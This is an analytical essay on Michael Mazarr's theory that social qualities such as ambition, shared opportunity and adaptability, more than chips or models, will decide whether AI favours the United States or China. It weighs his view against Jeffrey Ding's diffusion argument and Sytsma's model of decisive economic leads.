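# Michael Mazarr on artificial intelligence and the US-China rivalry

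## Mazarr's theory of what makes nations competitive

Michael J. Mazarr is a senior political scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that grew during the Cold War by advising the US military and now also studies health and education. He was previously a professor at the National War College, president of the Henry L. Stimson Center and a special assistant to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to the biography in RAND's *How Societies Can Succeed in the AI Era*. In an interview that RAND (2026) published in June 2026, he said he had begun working on artificial intelligence (AI) about two and a half years earlier, around the start of 2024, when RAND brought several national security specialists into its work on AI.

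His writing since then bears on whether AI will decide the rivalry between the United States and China. Mazarr thinks the answer depends mostly on what each society is like, and less on the chips, data centres and model quality that dominate much of the public discussion. His reasons go back to a theory of national competitiveness that he worked out before he turned to AI. He defines competitiveness as a country's capacity to sustain wealth, power and influence against rivals over decades, and traces it mainly to the character of a society.

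### The study for the Office of Net Assessment

The theory came out of a project for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's internal think tank. A net assessment compares the United States with a competitor in some area, such as air defence. Mazarr described the thinking behind the project in the Niskanen Center interview *Michael Mazarr on American decline and possible revival* (2022). US defence policy had turned towards rivalry with China and Russia, but people mostly discussed which weapons to buy and which technologies to bring home. The office's director, James Baker, suspected that economic and military strength had a deeper origin. He wanted the project to lay the groundwork for a net assessment of whole societies, above all those of the United States and China.

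The work took three years and had two phases, according to RAND's *National Dynamism*. The first phase lasted 15 months and led to Mazarr's 419-page report *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness* (2022) and his *Foreign Affairs* essay *What Makes a Power Great* (2022). Mazarr wrote the report himself, drawing on research by about half a dozen RAND colleagues and about eight outside historians.

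The team began with scholars who had compared the fortunes of nations, such as David Landes and Joel Mokyr, and with the literature on why Europe pulled ahead after about 1500. From these books it listed possible causes of national success, then looked for each one in twelve case studies ranging from ancient Rome to the present United States. It dropped some causes and merged or split others. Then it searched recent research for evidence on narrower questions, such as whether inequality slows growth. It judged success by absolute measures, such as a country's longevity and its ability to provide security and prosperity, and by relative ones, such as its record against rivals.

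### Seven qualities, and what they produce

The team settled on seven qualities. In *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness*, his summary of the report, Mazarr (2022) puts *national ambition and will* first. He describes it as an urge for achievement and superiority, with a sense of national destiny, that extends to individuals' work habits. The team found no country that rose to global predominance and stayed dynamic for long without some form of it. Another quality is *unified national identity*, a sense of coherence and common citizenship. Meiji Japan, which industrialised after 1868, had this sense, while Austria-Hungary did not.

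*Shared opportunity* is the degree to which all of a nation's people can work, advance, create and express ideas, whatever their family, party, gender, class or race. Mazarr judges each society by the standards of its time. Rome, which opened citizenship to peoples it had conquered, and industrial Britain drew talent from more of their people than their competitors did, though both look very restrictive today.

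Mazarr uses *active state* to mean an energetic and competent government that invests in national capabilities and creates the conditions for success. He does not mean a state-controlled economy, which he regards as counterproductive everywhere. *Effective institutions*, whether public or private, make commercial and social dealings easier, fill gaps that the state leaves and help solve social problems. His examples from Britain are Parliament, the financial sector and the navy.

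A *learning and adapting society* is eager for new ideas, spreads knowledge widely and keeps reassessing how it does things. Meiji Japan is again the example. It sent a significant share of its senior officials abroad for a year and a half to bring back lessons. Mazarr told the Niskanen Center that he regards this quality as the hub of the other six. The last quality is *competitive diversity and pluralism*. Diversity is variation in people's training, region and experience as well as their ethnicity. Pluralism means overlapping sources of authority and a public that tolerates multiplicity. Together they widen the range of talents and views and create useful domestic rivalries, as when one American state copies another's successful policy.

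All seven qualities can do harm in excess. Ambition can become overreach, shared identity can become orthodoxy, an active state can stifle the energy it meant to encourage, and too much pluralism can weaken national unity. Mazarr considers excessive ambition more dangerous than excessive shared opportunity. He doesn't expect much from any one quality alone. The strongest countries have most or all of them, and each quality strengthens the others. In declining countries, the loss of one tends to weaken the rest. He adds that the qualities depend on an elite that serves the public, and that geography, population, pandemics and a country's place in global trading networks also matter.

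Mazarr deliberately leaves economic growth, innovation, productivity and military sophistication off the list. In *What Makes a Power Great* he calls them "intervening factors". They add to a nation's power, but something in the society has to produce them first. The team at one stage included finance and investment as candidates, but removed them because they looked like products of more basic qualities. By the same reasoning, a lead in AI models would be an outcome, and the question would be what kind of society could produce, use and keep it.

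### Britain and France, America and the Soviet Union

Mazarr's favourite example is the Industrial Revolution. He told RAND that French scientists were advancing industrial innovation just as much as British ones, yet Britain became the leader. He credits a society more welcoming to entrepreneurs, a large supply of private capital, and networks of engineers who experimented with new techniques. Britain then needed 50 or 75 years of reforms on child labour, workers' rights, the environment and the political system to shape industry's effects on the country.

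By 1880 Britain was far more industrialised than France. *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* (Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, 2024), a paper from the project's second phase, cites an index of industrialisation from the historian Paul Kennedy that sets Britain's 1900 level at 100. On that index, Britain stood at 87 in 1880 and France at 28.

It is harder to say why the gap opened. The same paper acknowledges that scholars have debated the reasons for Britain's lead ever since, and rival explanations include high wages and natural resources. Britain and France differed in so many ways that comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. The comparison does support a narrower point that is probably more useful for the argument about AI, which is that France matched Britain in science and still fell far behind in industry.

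The Cold War is his other main case. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, many people concluded that it was overtaking the United States in basic science. The Soviet Union still lost the rivalry, which Mazarr attributes to American and allied societies being more dynamic, open and adaptable.

Economic size is an obvious alternative explanation. By Mazarr and colleagues' own figures, the American economy in 1950 was more than three times as large as the Soviet one. A country with that head start might have outlasted its rival with ordinary social qualities. Mazarr lists scale among the other influences on a nation's standing, but he usually leaves the head start out of the Sputnik story.

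Later history supports Mazarr's theory better. The Soviet Union grew quickly when growth came from heavy industry, but it could not keep up in the computer age. In the United States, venture capital, competition between firms and thousands of foreign-born engineers and entrepreneurs built the information economy. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also prospered from information technology, though all three were smaller than the United States.

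### A contest of governance

The seven qualities do not easily explain why Britain, after leading the first Industrial Revolution, fell behind the United States and Germany in the age of mass production. It had not obviously become a different sort of society. The 2024 paper addresses this with the idea of a competitive paradigm, the set of conditions in an era that determines what a nation must do to succeed. Family firms, for example, suited early industry much better than they suited mass production.

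Mazarr and colleagues find that success in every paradigm has two requirements. A country must lead in the era's main sources of economic value, and its people must accept its social contract, the implicit bargain over rights, benefits and duties, as legitimate. Leading powers usually fail to make the change from one era to the next, as Imperial Spain, the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union did. The authors see no reason to assume that the United States will be an exception.

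They predict a "governance revolution" in the period to roughly 2050. By governance they mean the ability of a whole society, including firms and charities, to solve its problems while remaining legitimate, accountable and mindful of the long term. They expect governance to become the main source of advantage because the large bureaucracies of the industrial age are getting worse at solving problems, while pandemics, extreme weather, financial crises and dangerous technologies are making those problems harder. On this view, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing becomes a contest over which system governs better. They consider AI very important, and think a country that lagged badly in it could fall behind as surely as those that failed to industrialise. But they reject what they call the "simplistic claim" that the coming era is the AI age.

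Mazarr and his co-authors acknowledge that the evidence for a general crisis of governance is mixed. The World Bank's governance indicators show no clear trend between 1996 and 2021, so the co-authors rely more on the growth of bureaucracy and on surveys of public trust, including one in which about 70 per cent of Americans said that the economic system unfairly favours the powerful. They describe their account of what a paradigm requires as a hypothesis.

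The later paper is also less favorable to open societies than the 2022 work, in which Mazarr found that an open, tolerant and experimental "Renaissance spirit" was most consistently associated with success. It allows that a nation may need neither democracy nor truly free markets, provided that it has access to foreign goods and ideas, room for experiment, sound institutions and capital to invest. China looks better placed to meet those conditions than the Soviet Union ever was, and AI might even provide some of the benefits of a lively market economy. But the authors point to rigid bureaucracy and rising inequality in China too, and leave open whether the Communist Party's present course can meet the conditions.

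### Hindsight, causation and measurement

The research team took many of its candidate causes from books that set out to explain success, then looked for them in countries whose fates it already knew. Anyone who knows that Britain won will easily find energy in British society. The team also studied losers, which gives some protection against this hindsight bias. But its finding that no dominant power rose without ambition covers only the powers that rose. Mazarr himself names overreach as one of the most common causes of decline, so many ambitious powers have failed, and a proper test would have to count them.

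Japan shows that judgments of a country's success depend on when they are made. Its economy grew by more than 7.5 per cent a year from the 1950s to 1973, but by between 0 and 2 per cent in most years since 1990. Mazarr and colleagues write that most observers in 1970 would have called Japan one of the great successes of the industrial age, but that by 2000 it had become a cautionary tale. They conclude that staying ahead depends as much on sensible policy and the response to setbacks as on a few broad social trends. That seems right, but it means the seven qualities explain somewhat less of a nation's success.

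Mazarr explains other awkward cases separately. He blames innovative Athens's defeat by conservative Sparta on a plague and the disastrous invasion of Sicily. The Netherlands and Singapore score well but are too small to lead the world, while Sweden and South Korea lost the drive to lead or never had it. Russia beat Napoleon in 1812 with land, weather and masses of peasant soldiers. Each explanation is plausible by itself, but a theory that allows this many exceptions becomes hard to refute.

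Mazarr's wording on causation varies. In the summary of the main report, he writes that the seven qualities "determine" a society's competitive standing, but in the list of findings he claims only some causal relationship in most of the case studies. He settles on the term "demonstrated causal association", meaning links that recur across several kinds of evidence but are not invariable or easy to quantify.

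The causes could therefore also run the other way. Rich countries can afford schools and laboratories, and winning makes people confident. Mazarr's feedback loops allow for some of this. The 2024 paper even counts the economic growth that made Britain's system legitimate as evidence of its sound social contract. If growth helps create the quality, finding the two together is weak evidence of which came first. Modern studies of single links, such as the one between social mobility and growth, are a better guide to cause, though they cannot show that the same links decide rivalries between great powers.

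Measurement is the weakest part of the theory. The data for earlier centuries were too poor for the team to score its cases, so there is no index. Mazarr told the Niskanen Center that the final list of qualities is "somewhat subjective", and said he would not mind if someone produced the evidence to remove one. The doctrine of balance makes the problem worse, because without a scale nobody can say how much ambition is too much until a country has overreached.

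Present-day data are richer but often indirect. To gauge American ambition, the *Foreign Affairs* essay cites a 2019 survey in which 55 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 29 said that their country was not exceptional, compared with 25 per cent of those over 60. Mazarr concedes that belief in American exceptionalism is not the same as ambition. From such indicators, he judged in 2022 that America's ambition, national identity, shared opportunity and capacity to learn and adapt were at serious risk. He did not rank the United States against China, although the work's eventual goal was to compare the two societies.

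## Why Mazarr thinks AI is mainly a test of societies

Mazarr applied this theory to AI in the RAND paper *A New Age of Nations* (January 2026) and explained his reasoning in the June interview with RAND. His argument has four premises. AI is a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of an economy, and it has a wider reach than any before it. Many countries will have access to it. How much each country gains will depend on the seven qualities. AI will itself strengthen or weaken those qualities. Mazarr concludes that the contest between the United States and China is primarily social.

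### The premises

Mazarr calls AI "potentially the most wide-ranging and influential general purpose technology in human history". He compares it with electricity, which transformed some industries, did much less for others at first, and never revolutionised teaching. AI, by contrast, is changing factories, universities and medicine at the same time.

Economists are more careful with the label. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity growth only until the market is saturated, from general-purpose technologies, which raise it for longer because they set off many further innovations. In July 2025 they considered AI's future effect on productivity uncertain. Mazarr's argument depends more on AI having broad effects than on any particular rate of productivity growth, because a technology that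 unsettles schools, jobs and government at once would test a society even if it added little to output.

He spends less time on access. He told RAND that the best-adapted societies will prosper most "even if a wider range of countries has access" to the technology. There is some support for the premise that access will spread. The newsletter writer Mike Elgan thinks a lasting monopoly is unlikely because American advances reach China through open models, training on the outputs of American models, proxy services, recruitment and theft (Elgan (2026), *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact*). The economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas, according to *Who’ll win AI race?* (Sweet (2026)). But the United States restricts exports to China to limit its access, so the premise partly depends on how well that policy works. It would also fail if one country could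 use a brief lead to settle the rivalry.

Even with equal access to AI models, countries would still differ in how many chips they had to run them, how much electricity they could supply and how large their economies were. Mazarr can answer that a healthy society produces these things, since his theory treats them as outcomes. That answer works for investment, but less well for population or for an industry built up decades ago. His conclusion follows only if the seven qualities matter more than these inherited advantages.

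It is also unclear how strong a conclusion Mazarr wants to draw. When RAND's interviewer described his thesis as "primarily social, not technological", he accepted the description. RAND put it more mildly when announcing an event on the paper, saying that success depends as much on people and governance as on the technology. Two months before the paper, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) called technology strategy "still the critical task" in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, but warned that plans limited to it fall short. In the same month as the paper, according to RAND's *Recapturing Technology Leadership* (2026), Mazarr proposed investments to win back the lead that China had taken in many advanced technologies.

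The milder version, that a country needs good AI but will also need more than that, is easier to defend. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reaches a similar view without any theory of national character. According to its *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, winning the AI race guarantees no economic, social or military benefit unless a country knows how it will turn the capability into one.

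### Ambition

Mazarr gives China as an example of AI feeding national ambition. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that came close to the leading American ones. Mazarr told RAND that the release set off an outpouring of nationalist pride in China, where many writers took it as a sign that the country was achieving its scientific ambitions. He thinks AI could have the same effect wherever people see their firms become more productive and their children do better at school.

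The example is slightly awkward for him, because the pride came from a technical success. In his theory, influence usually runs from society to technology, but here a good model seems to have strengthened the society. The example is also weak evidence of ambition as he defines it, because his definition includes ordinary people's work habits, which are much harder to change than patriotic commentary is to produce.

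He puts cognitive offloading, or letting a machine do thinking that people would otherwise do themselves, on the other side. He conflates two things here. People may lose heart because they expect AI to take their jobs or take control of society, or they may get out of practice at thinking because a model does it for them. The first is plainly a loss of ambition, but the second need not be. Someone who gives an AI model all the paperwork for a new business has offloaded a lot of thinking, but may be more ambitious than before. Mazarr says there is evidence that people come to rely on AI in this way, but such reliance is still a long way from a decline in national will.

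In the worst case Mazarr describes, AI empowers a very small number of people while most of the country loses its drive. The country might still grow stronger by some economic and military measures. Mazarr regards this as a danger to the country, but it also challenges his theory, because such a country might win. He has to assume that the loss of drive would eventually weaken it. That assumption was safe when armies and factories needed millions of capable people, but it is less safe if AI can do much of their work.

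### Shared opportunity

The same difficulty affects shared opportunity. AI could widen it by working as what Mazarr calls a co-pilot. RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026) reports that the organization uses a growing set of specially built AI tools to speed up and improve its research. But AI could also replace workers and make it seem that people can no longer get ahead by their own efforts.

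Mazarr says the outcome depends on "the choices we make". The journalist Brian Merchant, who has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI disrupted, would ask who makes those choices. In *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant 2026), he describes an old power struggle in which employers use new technology as leverage to deskill workers and make their jobs less secure. If he is right, whether AI becomes a co-pilot or a replacement depends less on national deliberation than on bargaining power.

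AI can also help some workers while replacing others. A model that lets one accountant do the work of three helps her and replaces two colleagues. Her employer gains, and so, at first, does the national economy. Mazarr's theory predicts harm later, when fewer people in the country are in a position to develop their talents. The extent of that harm would depend on how much the economy still relied on human talent, which we cannot learn from the history of earlier technologies.

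### The other qualities

An active state could get more done with AI. RAND's *Governing at the Speed of Change* (2025) describes state and local governments facing increasingly complex problems with shrinking workforces, and proposes using AI to ease their administrative work. The danger is that the state becomes too active. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the US government can already buy location, payment and browsing data on its citizens from commercial brokers. There used to be too much of this data to analyse, but McGuire writes in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI removes this limit at trivial cost.

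Mazarr is more interested in how people deal with institutions. He says Americans already feel powerless before the tax authorities, large corporations and the courts. A resident who uses AI to find a legal principle that a local agency has ignored gains some power over that agency. *Making AI Work for the Public* (2025) describes a community group whose members were tired of the city government's misperceptions of their neighbourhood, so they built an AI tool called On the Porch to represent it themselves. But an agency with better models than its residents could instead gain more power over them.

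AI is a powerful research tool for a learning and adapting society, and Mazarr wants educators to use it to study their own reforms. Cognitive offloading does its clearest harm to this capacity to learn, since a society cannot learn much if its members stop thinking problems through. CSET's *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026) announces an essay by Emelia Probasco on a similar question, how growing use of AI could affect military judgment.

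National identity and pluralism both depend on how citizens argue with one another. The Digitalist Papers' *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) describes AI as strengthening good and bad political actors alike. A candidate with little money can produce campaign materials that only rich candidates could once afford, which helps pluralism. A foreign intelligence service can now write convincing disinformation in a language its staff don't know, which can turn citizens against each other.

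### Agency in America and China

Mazarr links ambition, opportunity and legitimacy to agency, people's ability to direct their own lives and influence the institutions that affect them. People have little reason to be ambitious if they think their efforts make no difference. They can't make much of an opportunity if a machine has taken over the part of the job that taught them something. And they are unlikely to regard institutions as legitimate if they have no influence over them. He therefore thinks the same AI model can strengthen one society by giving people more control over their lives and weaken another by taking that control away from them.

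However, agency is not one of the seven qualities, and it includes both personal agency, such as being able to start a business or learn a trade, and political agency. A government could use AI to expand personal agency while restricting political agency, and China might try to do that. Mazarr calls responsiveness to citizens essential "for a democracy in the long run". Like his 2024 paper with Dale-Huang and Sargent, this leaves open how much political agency a country without democracy needs to compete.

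Mazarr sees the United States as poorly prepared. AI is reaching a society that already has deep divisions and little trust, and there is "almost zero dialogue" about how to make Americans feel that AI has increased their agency. He says less about China. Its central government has moved faster than the United States in telling schools to teach pupils about AI, but he adds that nobody knows how much of this schools have done.

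China has also made the spread of AI through its economy a national goal. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Brookings, 2026), given as testimony to a congressional committee in April, describes Chinese policymakers as less interested in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) than in using AI across many industries and services. Their "AI Plus" programme is meant to promote this use, but it is a statement of intent and does not show that firms and schools are using AI well.

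The comparison raises a problem for Mazarr, who believes that governments cannot impose a successful response to a technological revolution from the top. If he is right, China's faster directives should not matter much, and if they do matter, reform from below is less necessary than he thinks. Evidence on what happens in Chinese classrooms would help to show which is true.

### Distrust and division

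Mazarr's greatest worry is that AI will worsen the distrust and fragmentation already in American society. He says people could at least grasp the basic principle of a railway engine, but most don't understand how AI works. He compares the resulting sense of lost control with the mood behind Brexit and its slogan, "take back control". Some California universities have tried to make students use AI so that they become comfortable with it, but some students refuse, partly because of the electricity and water it uses.

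Polls from 2026 support part of this. McGuire cites an NBC survey in which 26 per cent of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46 per cent had negative ones. The Pew Research Center released figures in March showing that only 10 per cent of Americans were more excited than concerned about AI. AI is unpopular even though, as Mazarr acknowledges, millions of Americans use it extensively.

Dislike of a technology is different from division among citizens, though. Calls for regulation come from both left and right, McGuire reports, and state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025. Shared suspicion of AI companies could give Americans of different parties something to agree on. The polls fit better with another of Mazarr's fears, that people will decide their elected officials do not care about their interests. The government could well cause this by promoting an unpopular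 technology as vital to the nation.

### Reform in a few years

Britain took 50 to 75 years to reform its industrial society. Mazarr says that Americans concerned about AI need to work out what to do in "the next couple of years", and would give experiments in education two to five years. He doesn't explain how a society could reform so much faster than Britain did.

Some of his own work allows for slower change. He and Agachi wrote in 2025 that AI's effect on the standing of nations might take longer to emerge than some enthusiasts claim. The two positions are compatible if the disruption comes early and the gains in national power come late, as they did in industrial Britain, where children worked in mills long before Parliament had passed most of the reforms. But both could come early. Robusto (2025) argues in *The Technologist-Economist Disconnect* that economists expect manageable changes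 in employment partly because they rely on the usual idea of a general-purpose technology, which fits AI poorly. He notes that leading developers were forecasting systems that could outperform humans at virtually all tasks as soon as 2027.

Mazarr's remedies, which RAND listed in a newsletter in February 2026, begin with AI competence in government and AI skills across society. He also wants to improve the information citizens receive, cut public bureaucracy and support uses of AI that widen opportunity. Schools, employers and charities can start teaching the basics at once, and Mazarr asks individuals only to read a little, try the models and find out what their representatives say about AI. He hopes this will make people less afraid. It may help those who find AI mysterious, but it is less useful to people who understand AI well enough and expect to lose their jobs to it.

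Mazarr would have policymakers take up education first. He wants them to agree on principles, let different schools and teachers try different things, collect data and keep what works. That is sensible when nobody knows the answer, but the models will change during the experiments. McGuire cites two studies that found AI capabilities doubling about every four months. At that rate, a two-year trial would span six doublings, a 64-fold increase, and its results would come from pupils using tools that schools had since replaced. The experiments would have to test practices that will still matter when the models change, such as having pupils attempt a problem before they ask for help.

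Government evaluation of models before release could also begin soon. Mazarr values it partly because it would show Americans that someone is looking after their interests. He welcomed a recent executive order on the subject, probably the one that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to an essay in Time, that order is mainly a plan to stay ahead of China. Evaluation for that purpose might still make models safer, but it would reassure the public only if people could see what the evaluators found and what they did about it.

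Reforms that change who holds power are harder, and Mazarr does not think Washington can lead them alone. In Britain, he says, each reform typically needed some mix of popular activists, elites and well-known cultural figures. He expects states, local governments, philanthropies and firms to carry out most of the reform today. They already make many of the relevant decisions, and with so much uncertainty it helps to have many places trying different things. People who take part in a reform also gain some of the agency it is supposed to protect. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, likewise assigns tasks to everyone from individuals to national governments, and suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could compound over time.

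More of this seems to be under way than Mazarr's "almost zero dialogue" suggests. *Making AI Work for the Public* reports 700 state bills that advanced in the first half of 2025, along with many city pilots and training requirements for state employees. It also says that most of this activity aims to improve what government already does, which falls short of the social movement Mazarr has in mind.

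Reform from below also needs support from national government. The British movements won many of their victories through Acts of Parliament, and Mazarr accepts that the federal government will eventually have to act. But the federal government can also obstruct reform. The policy framework the White House released in March 2026 focused on overriding state AI rules, which would close off one of the main routes he recommends.

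Some of the work has to come before the crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 RAND games in which players faced profound economic disruption from advanced AI, and sets out the capabilities and plans the players thought a government would need to have ready. Mazarr's gradual, plural process could supply some of these, but it is poorly suited to an emergency in which jobs disappear within months.

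In its rivalry with China, the United States has to adapt faster than China does, but it does not have to finish its reforms in five years. China faces much the same technology at about the same time. Mazarr's timetable is therefore less unreasonable than the comparison with Britain suggests, unless one country can turn a lead of a year or two into a permanent one.

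## Could a lead in AI technology settle the rivalry?

Many people in American national security circles think a lead in AI could settle the rivalry. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who disagrees with them, says in the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that they see a sprint to AGI that will end within a few years and give the winner a permanent technological lead and a decisive military advantage. The American AI developer Anthropic makes a related case in *2028* (2026). It expects AI to become powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and thinks the United States and its allies have only a limited time to set the terms of the competition. Anthropic would gain from policies that hold back its Chinese competitors, but its argument still needs to be addressed.

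Once AI can do much of the work of improving AI, a country with slightly better models could develop the next ones sooner. A lead of a few months could then widen, even if the leading country is no more ambitious or better educated than its rival. If the lead widened until one country had superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks), that country could outproduce and outfight its rival while schools and courts in both countries were still adapting. Mazarr's seven qualities work over decades, so they would act too slowly to affect the outcome. This could happen only if AI progress sped up further progress, rivals couldn't copy it quickly, and the leader could turn capability into power without waiting for slow adoption.

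### Whether progress feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) built an economic model to find out when an early lead in AGI would last. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Each gap affects the others. Better technology spreads more widely, wide use teaches developers how to improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

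In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and there are only two gaps, one in technology and one in use. If each gap would shrink by about 20 per cent a year on its own, both have a growth rate (λ) of −0.2. β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens its use. The lead still grows if βρ is greater than the product of the two growth rates, here 0.04, so two feedbacks of 0.25 each would be enough. A lead can therefore compound without AI doing any AI research. If the technology gap's own growth rate is positive, the technical lead directly drives its own growth, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

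He ran 4,000 simulations. In about a fifth of them the follower caught up. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those extreme cases included an intelligence explosion. In the remaining runs the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with the extreme outcome only from about 42 per cent to about 60 per cent.

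These percentages are not probabilities. Sytsma let the two feedbacks take any value from zero to one because they have no empirical precedent, and a narrower range could have produced very different shares. He also assumes that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, that firms can deploy it reliably and that nobody loses control of it. The model shows that the decisive-lead argument is coherent and that its extreme version depends heavily on an intelligence explosion, but it cannot show that such an explosion will happen.

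The pace of AI gives the argument some support. McGuire's figure of capabilities doubling about every four months is far faster than the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies. But rapid progress can have other causes. Brookings reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, and spending on that scale would raise capabilities quickly even without AI helping with the research. Better evidence of feedback would be progress that kept accelerating after the growth in money and staff had slowed.

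### Copying and computing power

The second premise looks weak if it is about models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and later posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Moonshot claimed that K3 was comparable to the best American models, but a joint US and British government assessment put it closer to six months behind in cyber capabilities. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), McGuire estimates that China is six to eight months behind overall and is not falling further back.

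Part of the explanation is distillation, in which a company queries a stronger model up to millions of times and trains its own model on the answers. The White House says Moonshot did this to American models and trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire points out that distillation can replace only part of the training process. K3 is also too large for an ordinary computer and must run on advanced chips, almost all of which American firms make. He concludes that China increasingly depends on American technology to keep its place.

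The premise is stronger if it is about computing power. Colin Kahl's *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither country can achieve true dominance, but it also puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70 per cent and China's at about ten. A summary of Sytsma's report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, distinguishes catching up in models from catching up in economic results. China could match an American model and still run only a seventh as many copies. If those copies were doing AI research, that difference could matter more than the six months.

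Also, a steady lag of six to eight months counts against a decisive lead only if AI progress isn't speeding itself up. If capabilities double every four months, the leader is about three to four times ahead, and that ratio stays the same as long as the pace does. If AI research accelerated until capabilities doubled every two months, the same lag would put the leader 8 to 16 times ahead.

The leader could make copying harder by keeping its best model secret, since rivals could not query it and train their own models on its answers. But it would lose the income and experience that come from selling the model. Secrecy suits a country that expects an intelligence explosion, but it hurts one that expects to win by using AI throughout its economy.

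### From capability to power

Ding thinks the second kind of country will win. His RAND paper *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the United States is training for a sprint when the real contest is a "diffusion marathon". Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its inventors into everyday use, and Ding expects it to take decades.

Ding's best example is the electric factory, which he described on a podcast from the think tank ECIPE, *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*. Factories had used one central steam engine to drive every machine through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced it with electric motors that each drove a group of machines. They got the full benefit only after they gave every machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit. In the United States, it took about four decades from the first dynamo for electricity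 to raise productivity across the economy. Ding dates the present period of AI from 2012, when a deep-learning system outperformed older methods in an image-recognition competition. He does not expect a huge effect on productivity in any country before 2030.

The comparison may no longer hold, because an AI system that could do any intellectual task could do what electric motors could not: plan the reorganisation, train the staff or run a new firm that had never employed anyone. Ding accepts that diffusion has become somewhat faster, but notes that computers still took decades to show up in productivity statistics. People had to work out what to do with those computers, so they are a poor guide to AGI, though a reasonable one to AI that still needs a lot of supervision.

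Some uses of AI hardly need diffusion. McGuire warns of models on the level of Anthropic's Mythos, which can hack companies autonomously. An intelligence agency could use such a model with a small staff and no change to the wider economy. This is probably the best evidence for the third premise, although a successful hacking campaign would be far from settling a rivalry between two large countries.

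Sytsma's own results leave more time for social factors to matter than the idea of a sprint suggests. Even with an intelligence explosion, the leader took about ten years on average to reach 100 times the follower's income. That is enough time for voters to turn against AI or for firms to misuse it. Jackson measures a country's gains from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, and by that measure a reckless leader could lose ground. The decade helps the follower less. Sytsma finds that the follower's attempts to close the gap work much better early on, and generally have little effect once an intelligence explosion is under way.

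### Where Ding and Mazarr part

Ding and Mazarr agree that AI is a general-purpose technology and that inventing it first will not be enough. They also give similar accounts of industrial Britain. Ding gives less credit to great inventors such as James Watt than to Britain's many engineers, whose practical knowledge of mechanics let them put iron machinery to work in one industry after another. He rejects cheap coal as the deciding factor because the Netherlands also had access to it by the time the machinery spread.

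Ding claims less than Mazarr, however. He told ECIPE that his book does not fully explain Britain's rise. He assumes that technology was the driving force and examines how it made Britain more productive than its rivals. The institutions he studies are mainly those that teach engineering skills. Mazarr's claim covers national success as a whole, so it includes national identity, ambition and the public's acceptance of the nation's institutions as well as skills.

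Ding could therefore be right and Mazarr wrong. A country might train millions of people to use AI, raise its productivity and overtake its rival while its citizens trusted one another less every year. Evidence that diffusion matters supports the part of Mazarr's theory about skills and learning, but gives little support to the rest. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, take a position between the two. They count at least five AI races, of which innovation is only one. Another is the race to bring AI into the economy while managing the disruption.

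The two men have also described China differently. Ding told the Senate in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) that China was far from being a science and technology superpower, judged by its capacity for diffusion. Mazarr wrote in January 2026 that China led the world in several dozen technologies. Both could be true, since Ding's claim is about spreading technology and Mazarr's is mostly about developing it. But Ding's judgment is now three years old, and China has since made adoption a priority. Kyle Chan, who gave the Brookings testimony, explains in his written statement that China focuses on efficiency and adoption partly because it has limited access to computing power and capital.

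### Leapfrogging China

Mazarr's claim about China comes from *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* (Mazarr, 2026), which is almost entirely about technology. He argues that the United States cannot win back its position by competing head-on in solar cells, batteries or 5G networks. China accounts for almost a third of world manufacturing, has the largest scientific workforce and subsidises its firms heavily. He proposes that the United States and its partners develop the technologies that will replace the current ones, so that buyers switch away from products such as China's solar cells.

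He suggests five fields as examples: non-silicon computer chips, post-5G communications, new forms of energy, medical diagnosis and advanced manufacturing. AI is not one of the five, though it would be a tool in all of them. He wants public money to go where private investors hold back, and they are already investing heavily in AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private American investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

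Mazarr starts by asking how to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but later describes a fund of $50 billion or $100 billion, which Japan, South Korea, the European Union and others could double or triple. The money would pay for many experiments, and markets would pick most of the winners. One of his models is the physics laboratory CERN, because its members share both costs and results. Another is NATO's innovation fund. The partners would probably also adopt common standards, which would draw other countries towards their technology and away from China's.

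Mazarr admits that many of the bets would fail, that nobody can produce a breakthrough on demand and that more partners would give China more chances to steal the results. He also expects China to respond with leapfrog programmes of its own. He proposes to keep producing advances, each of which might be worth having even if China matched it within a few years. Unlike the sprint to AGI, this strategy relies on temporary leads. Mazarr does not call for American dominance in any field and doubts that it can last.

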